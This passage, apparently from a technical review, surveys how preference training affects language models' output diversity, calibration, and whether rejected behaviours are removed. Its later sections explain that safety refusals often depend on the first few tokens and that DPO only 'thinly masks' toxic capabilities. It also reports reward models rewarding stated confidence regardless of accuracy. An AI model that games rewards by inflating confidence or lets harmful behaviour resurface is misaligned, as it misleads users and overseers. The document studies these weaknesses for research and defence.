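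Verbalized sampling, their own remedy, needs no training. It asks a model for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. On a poem-writing task, Tülu 3 70B after DPO kept 23.8% of the pretrained model's semantic diversity with ordinary prompting and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. The model could evidently still produce much of the variety that ordinary prompting no longer brought out.

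Asking for several responses at once accounts for some of the gain. When people rated pairs of jokes for dissimilarity on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a request for a list of jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. For poems and stories, asking for a list helped much less, and asking for probabilities accounted for more of the gain.

### Which training stage narrows the outputs?

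Researchers initially blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. In 2022, *mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same templated answer to many similar questions. The post linked this to RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. A follow-up Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When asked for a random number up to 100, this model did not share text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97.

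One commenter replied that text-davinci-003's poems were still much more alike, and that token-level entropy could fail to reflect this. For example, stories that all end with a wedding can still vary widely in wording. The Olmo 3 story results later supported this point, as the wording became more varied while the meaning became less varied.

Karouzos and colleagues could examine the stages separately because the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after each one. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same pretrained model:

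- **Think** (three checkpoints) learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) started from the Think model after SFT. It had a second round of SFT on data from more varied sources, without reasoning traces, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with different kinds of reward.

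The pretrained model was the thirteenth. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, fiction and contested questions of value. They removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

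| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with about the same diversity but lost it at different stages. Think lost much of its diversity during SFT, and little remained when DPO began. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to Think having only two teachers, whose responses cover a narrow range. Instruct entered DPO with more diversity, and DPO removed over a third of it. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

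The loss of diversity also varied by task. In Think, diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. On fiction, it fell by 63% in both lines, but a language model used as a judge chose their stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore diversity, so reasoning before answering does not cause the loss.

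RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because a model that still makes many different mistakes will have varied outputs. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

Losing variety is good if the missing responses were wrong. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 responses and over only the correct ones.

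Suppose the pretrained model has a diversity score of 0.30 over all its responses and 0.25 over the correct ones, and a trained model scores 0.10 on both. Total diversity has fallen by 0.20, and diversity among correct responses by 0.15. So three quarters of the loss is real narrowing among correct responses, and the rest comes from removing errors.

The measured share of real narrowing depended heavily on the task:

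| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three test sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Under 10% |

When outputs really do become less varied, repeated sampling helps less. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve at 93%, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

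The split between errors and narrowing is approximate. The second measure includes only prompts with at least two correct responses, so the pretrained model's score may come from easier prompts than the trained models' scores.

The study also compares finished models rather than varying one ingredient at a time. Think and Instruct differ in their DPO data as well as their SFT data, and Instruct's SFT began from a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. Instruct's −38% therefore reflects a partial recovery, not the effect of broader data on a fresh pretrained model. All the checkpoints come from one model family at one size. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but their comparison can show only that data composition and diversity loss vary together.

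### Fewer ways to continue a sentence

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many next tokens a model effectively chooses among as it writes. Their branching factor is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over responses and $N$ is the response length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Over ten tokens, that amounts to 59,049 equally likely continuations. Halving the factor to 1.5 leaves only 58.

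In the Llama models tested, the post-trained versions had a branching factor two to five times lower than the pretrained versions. The difference was largest in the first few tokens, where the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin in a certain style, for example with "Sure", and that such openings lead into predictable text the pretrained model could already write. To test this, they had the pretrained Llama-3-70B write responses and let the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a word whenever the larger model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped afterwards. Some of the drop may have been automatic, since the smaller model supplied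 words only where the larger one was unsure.

Sampling settings also have less effect when the branching factor is low. When Yang and colleagues sampled more freely on science questions, the pretrained Llama-3-70B's accuracy dropped from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the Instruct version's dropped only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Looser sampling changed little for the Instruct model because it had few alternatives. This makes the model reliable, but raising the temperature restores little variety.

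### Tasks that need unpredictability

Some tasks require varied answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The pretrained models' answers were fairly close to an even spread, with 7 slightly more common. The post-trained models chose 7 far more often, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread.

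When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the overall frequencies became more even, but the sequences were still not random. Random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeated numbers, as did those from the pretrained models, but sequences from the post-trained models most often contained none.

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that was given the probability of each move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. In the hiding game, the model picked one of seven places and lost if the program looked there. The scores are for the models with 70 billion parameters and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

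| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

DPO did about twice as much damage as SFT in rock paper scissors, but SFT did more damage in the hiding game. The smaller models showed the same pattern. In a small poetry contest with human judges, the pretrained models wrote the most original poems, though the post-trained models' poems tended to be more pleasant to read.

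Instruction-tuned models can fail to produce an even spread of answers even when they can describe one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt asked for a uniform choice. For some prompts, the top option's logit was more than 14 above its rivals', which makes it over a million times as likely as each rival. At a temperature of 2, which halves the gap, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

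### How much comes from pushing responses down?

Comparing SFT with DPO gives a rough limit on how much the negative gradient could reduce variety, since only DPO has one. The table combines results from three of the studies above. The OLMo 2 figures are the drops Yang and colleagues report for each stage, and the others are percentages of the pretrained model's value.

| Model | Measure | Loss at SFT | Loss at DPO |
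|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Semantic diversity, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Semantic diversity, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | Semantic diversity, poems | 54% | 22% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Branching factor, stories | 42% | 21% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Branching factor, stories | 15% | 26% |
| RLHFlow | Branching factor, stories | 42% | 4% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in five of the six cases, and in those five DPO accounted for roughly a third of the loss or less. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses a different measure and attributes the loss to DPO instead. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, the share of questions for which all the sampled answers fell into a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO. But these changes are small, and more than a third of the rise came during SFT. The share was only 0.5% in a version of Tülu 3 trained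 with DPO and reinforcement learning, so Liu also concludes that the severity of the loss depends on the training recipe.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can raise or lower a model's diversity, moving it towards that of the fine-tuning data. But that data is often narrow. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

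Much of that narrow data comes from other models, which complicates the comparison. The teacher models for Olmo 3 Think had already been through reinforcement learning. If pushing responses down made the teachers' outputs less varied, the student picked up that reduced variety during SFT, and it appears in the table as an effect of SFT.

Even the variety lost during DPO could have causes other than its downward push. The upward push favours particular responses, the ideal solution is already narrow, and any bias towards typical text in the preference labels narrows it further. The evidence on the downward push depends on where the rejected responses come from. With fixed pairs, squeezing is a reason to expect less variety. In the experiments described earlier, where models learned from their own samples, training that only pushed down wrong answers preserved pass@256, while training that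 only raised correct answers reduced it. In the RLHFlow checkpoints, DPO and PPO reduced the branching factor by about the same amount, but a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new samples reduced it less.

Pushing responses down is therefore probably a secondary cause of the loss of variety in most of these models. It probably contributes more when the pairs are fixed and the model's outputs are still varied after SFT. A firmer estimate would require training the same SFT model with and without DPO's downward push and comparing how varied the outputs are, which none of these studies did.

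## Does the model's confidence become less reliable?

When preference training concentrates probability on fewer answers, the model becomes more confident in those answers, whether or not they are right. Most studies that compare models before and after DPO or reinforcement learning find that confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy. Some find exceptions, and fairly simple corrections remove much of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

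### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. The model is then overconfident by 15 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to all levels of confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

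Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_b$ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and $c_b$ is the model's average confidence in them. If the model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 55 are right, the gap in that bin is 5 points and the ECE over both bins is 10 points.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help find errors. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

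Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. For multiple-choice questions, they usually read it from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For longer answers, they can sample repeatedly and count how often the same answer comes up, or ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. Token probabilities and stated confidence can disagree, and fixing one may not fix the other.

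### Why overconfidence is the expected result

Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B on a set of questions it can't tell apart, and A is right for 60% of them. Averaged over those questions, the next-token loss used in pretraining and SFT is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for rescaling that confidence would reduce the next-token loss. Pretraining should already make such easy improvements, so pretrained models should be fairly well calibrated.

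Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, on questions where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If the model answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The model that earns the most reward always answers A, so it is 100% confident but right only 60% of the time.

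DPO leads to a similar result. If raters prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this requires a margin $m$ of about 4.1. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained model gives A about 98% of their combined probability. If the data contain only one comparison of A and B, the best margin is infinite, as explained earlier. The loss does not train the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are correct.

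### The first evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. Both versions performed about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. But the comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show which stage caused the change.

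*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues, had already found that a model trained with RLHF appeared very miscalibrated. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so raising the temperature makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. At a temperature of 2.5, for example, two options at 99% and 1% move to 86% and 14%. The same temperature worked across several tests, which suggests that training had mostly made the probabilities more extreme and left useful information in them. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

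### Comparing models before and after training

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size, but post-trained models were often overconfident.

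To separate the training stages, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated. This comparison isolates the effect of DPO better than the GPT-4 comparison does, though it covers only one line of models. Poor calibration can also arise without preference training. Pretrained models became underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned before answering, because their samples disagreed even when the most common answer was almost always right.

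Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B with three methods on the same data and tested it on seven tasks. To measure its confidence, they used the probabilities of the answer options for some tasks, and for others the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
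| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both GRPO and DPO, although Xie and colleagues' abstract says both made confidence less reliable. They attribute the falls to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. Higher accuracy could account for 3.1 of the 4.6 points by which ECE fell under DPO, and 2.4 of the 2.8 under GRPO. DPO did make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. SFT repaired the starting model's calibration much better than further DPO or GRPO did. But that model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much DPO or GRPO damages a well-calibrated model.

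In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tracked its confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that as GRPO raised accuracy, confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

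Other comparisons found better calibration after post-training in at least some models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found lower ECE and higher AUROC in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their pretrained versions, at every size tested. This is compatible with the high ECE that Xie and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B, since a model can be better calibrated than its pretrained version and still be overconfident. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found mixed results on trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Both studies compare whole training pipelines, so they do not isolate the effect of preference training.

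Measured confidence also depends on how researchers present the answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Some of the measured overconfidence may therefore come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format.

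### Confidence stated in words

Stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. But preference training can inflate stated confidence too.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. They compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and a Tulu 2 7B model before and after DPO. The SFT models used a range of scores, but after preference training they mostly gave scores near the top.

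Leng and colleagues traced this to reward models. They took responses from RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even for rejected responses. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its reward by stating more confidence without becoming more accurate.

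*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements expressing certainty and −1.86 for statements expressing doubt. Raising the temperature did not stop language models from choosing expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt, so the fix that worked for token probabilities does not carry over to wording.

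### Repairs after training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute poor calibration to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response over another far more strongly than human raters do. They argue that this strong preference carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. They show the overconfidence experimentally but didn't vary the degree of collapse to test whether it was the cause.

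They compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning. The basic form of the latter is SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The table gives ECE in percentage points on other questions from the same datasets.

| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
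| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points and left general answer quality roughly unchanged. On a science test from outside the training data, it clearly beat temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral but not for Llama. A stronger version, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but Llama's ECE was still 9.0, even with an added calibration penalty. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because their calibration was notably poor, so the "After DPO" column overstates how badly calibrated a typical model is.

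A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident by different amounts on different inputs. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts a separate temperature for each token, and reports improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier calibration methods.

Developers can also choose a temperature without knowing the correct answers. The method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) matches the post-trained model's confidence to the pretrained model's on questions where both choose the same answer. On medical questions, it reduced the ECE of a Llama model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. *SupportCal* (2026) found that including some of the questions on which the two models disagree can help further, but that the benefit shrinks as nearly all of them are included.

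Better calibration can let developers choose how cautious a system should be. Xie, Liu and Yao had Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

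### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward for a right answer, in a method called RLCR. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $c = p$, and its value is then $p^2$. The best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

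If the penalty is a logarithmic score instead of the squared error, the model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying to be right. An answer with an even chance of being right earns at most $0.5 + \log 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy compared with GRPO, which they attribute to a conflict between the two goals. When a model is overconfident, updates that make it more accurate tend to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, gives separate rewards to the tokens of the solution and the tokens of the stated confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as GRPO. DCPO trains the stated confidence, so the token probabilities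 of the solutions could remain as sharp as before.

Leng and colleagues instead trained the reward model to score chosen responses higher when they state high confidence and rejected responses higher when they state low confidence. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this reduced ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO.

Tests of finished models can work against these repairs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so it is always better to guess. It proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

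### Is the downward push to blame?

The evidence suggests that overconfidence comes more from sharpening in general than from the negative gradient. In the 60% example above, the ideal model is overconfident, and a method that only rewarded right answers would also produce it. The one-sided training described earlier fits this, since entropy fell quickly when models trained only on correct responses but not when they trained only on mistakes. However, those experiments did not measure calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* found worse calibration in reasoning models trained with SFT alone, which has no negative gradient. With fixed preference pairs, squeezing could still add to overconfidence.

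*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a downward push need not harm calibration. It trained models on synthetic data to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes and rewarded accurate probabilities. PPO reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005, and RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others, reached 0.002, even though both methods push down samples that score worse than expected. GRPO ended with an ECE of 0.239, but this fell to 0.002 when the advantages were no longer divided by the group's standard deviation. Once the predictions were mostly above 50%, rewards varied more within a group when the event did not happen than when it did. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrank the penalty for misplaced confidence more than the gain from justified confidence, which pushed the predictions too high.

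## Is the rejected behaviour removed or only made unlikely?

Preference training usually makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing the model's ability to produce it. Researchers found that models trained with DPO to avoid toxic text still had the internal components that promote it. Further training on harmless data can make the behaviour more common again. Even a behaviour that almost never occurs in testing can occur many times in a widely used product.

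A model that stops showing a behaviour in tests could be in any of three states:

- It can no longer produce the behaviour.
- It can produce the behaviour but rarely does.
- It rarely produces the behaviour in situations like those in training, but often does in others.

Preference training cannot reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, a behaviour counts as removed if neither a new context nor a little further training brings it back. A model could give a thousand harmless answers to ordinary prompts whether the behaviour has been removed or only made unlikely. To tell the difference, researchers have to look inside the model, change the context, train the model further or estimate very small probabilities.

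### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this question closely, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic and compared the model's weights and internal activity before and after.

Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $v_i$, which is part of the weights, and an activation $m_i$, which depends on the text. Together the neurons add

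$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

to the model's running representation of the text. Each vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, and some vectors mainly promote swear words or insults. To find these, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's representations, then looked for vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier's. Subtracting one such vector in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts known to provoke toxic text, so the vector does influence what the model writes.

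They then trained the model on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 steered towards toxic text. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but it left the toxic vectors essentially unchanged, and all the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values.

Training lowered the activations of the toxic neurons through many tiny weight changes in earlier layers. Together, these changes shifted the running representation away from the region where the toxic neurons become active. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

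The model's predictions also show that the behaviour became less likely but did not disappear. Before DPO, GPT-2's most likely next word after "Holy" was a swear word. After DPO, it was "cow", but the same swear word still ranked fourth.

### Toxic neurons explain little of the drop

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, corrects this account. The researchers repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left the other neurons unchanged. If the 256 neurons were responsible for DPO's effect, toxicity should have dropped about as much as it did under DPO.

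| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's drop | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |

The rest of the drop came from small shifts across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved the representation away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, so DPO's effect was the net result of many opposing changes.

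Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that moved the model away from toxic text into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxic text and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered activations in neurons whose vectors point towards toxic text and raised them in those whose vectors point away. Neurons with negative activations matter because the activation functions in these models let a mostly inactive neuron keep a small negative value instead of zero, so slight changes in tens of thousands of them can add up.

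Changing all four groups of neurons lowered toxicity further than DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. This partly follows from how the groups were defined, since they include every neuron that moved the representation away from the toxic direction and none that moved it back. The result shows that the effect is spread across many neurons, but not that there are four separate mechanisms.

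The neurons also reinforce one another. In Llama, changing the groups one after another produced 3%, 12%, 41% and finally 85% of DPO's drop. The low shares for toxic neurons therefore measure their effect when changed alone, and they could contribute more alongside other changes.

The correction changes the explanation of how DPO works, but it supports the earlier conclusion that the model keeps the ability to write toxic text. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities as "thinly masked". Both studies concern toxic language in models of at most 8 billion parameters and used the same kind of artificial training pairs, so other behaviours could work differently.

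### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training can also leave a behaviour likely in some contexts, even within a single response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how far the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each position $k$:

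$$D_k = \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how the models begin a response, and had much less effect on how they would continue a harmful answer already started.

If a model's response begins with a refusal, the rest is often safe too. On harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained versions begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretrained models have already learned how refusals usually continue, so training can achieve good safety scores by changing little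 more than the opening.

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than to begin with a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people rarely write examples in which a response starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples. Once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, the later parts of harmful answers almost never appear in the samples, so training has little chance to make them less likely.

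### Later tests of depth

The same pattern appears in newer models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured a KL divergence between Llama 3.1 8B and its pretrained model of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals also depend heavily on the start of the response in several other model families, although the models' internal states still reflect the harm later in the response.

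Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to a weaker training signal at later tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a response begins as a refusal or a harmful answer, the pretrained model can predict the rest with some confidence. If it gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the sensitivity of its probabilities to changes in the logits (measured as a squared norm) is below $2\epsilon$. SFT and DPO then have little effect on later tokens.

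The assumption is too strong for real text. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, not close to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 1, which is too loose to show that later updates are small. The result also describes only the start of training. As a rejected token becomes less likely, DPO's downward push on its logit grows relative to the overall weight on the pair.

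DPO on fixed pairs could affect tokens further into a response than training on the model's own samples, because the rejected response can be a complete harmful answer, and DPO pushes down the probability of every token in it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in safety behaviour, measuring how much log-probability each token of an unsafe response lost during training. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely.

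Their own method orders the pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages, replacing the reference model with the current model after each stage. Each replacement resets the margin to zero, so DPO's updates return to full strength. The average loss at the same positions rose to 9.0 per token, and the share of harmful responses on three safety benchmarks was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% under standard DPO.

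So the change need not be concentrated in the first few tokens. But a large fall in the probability of particular words doesn't show what the model would write instead. It could write a refusal, a differently worded harmful answer or nonsense.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the behaviour persisted in categories of harm that training had barely covered. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 16.5% of test prompts in well-covered categories, but to 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data. With the staged method, these figures were 4.4% and 7.5%.

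Models that reason before answering can show a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The difference between its safety-trained and untrained versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. *SAVeR²* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model reason about safety. The trained model differed greatly from the starting model throughout its responses to safety prompts, but only a little on general prompts.

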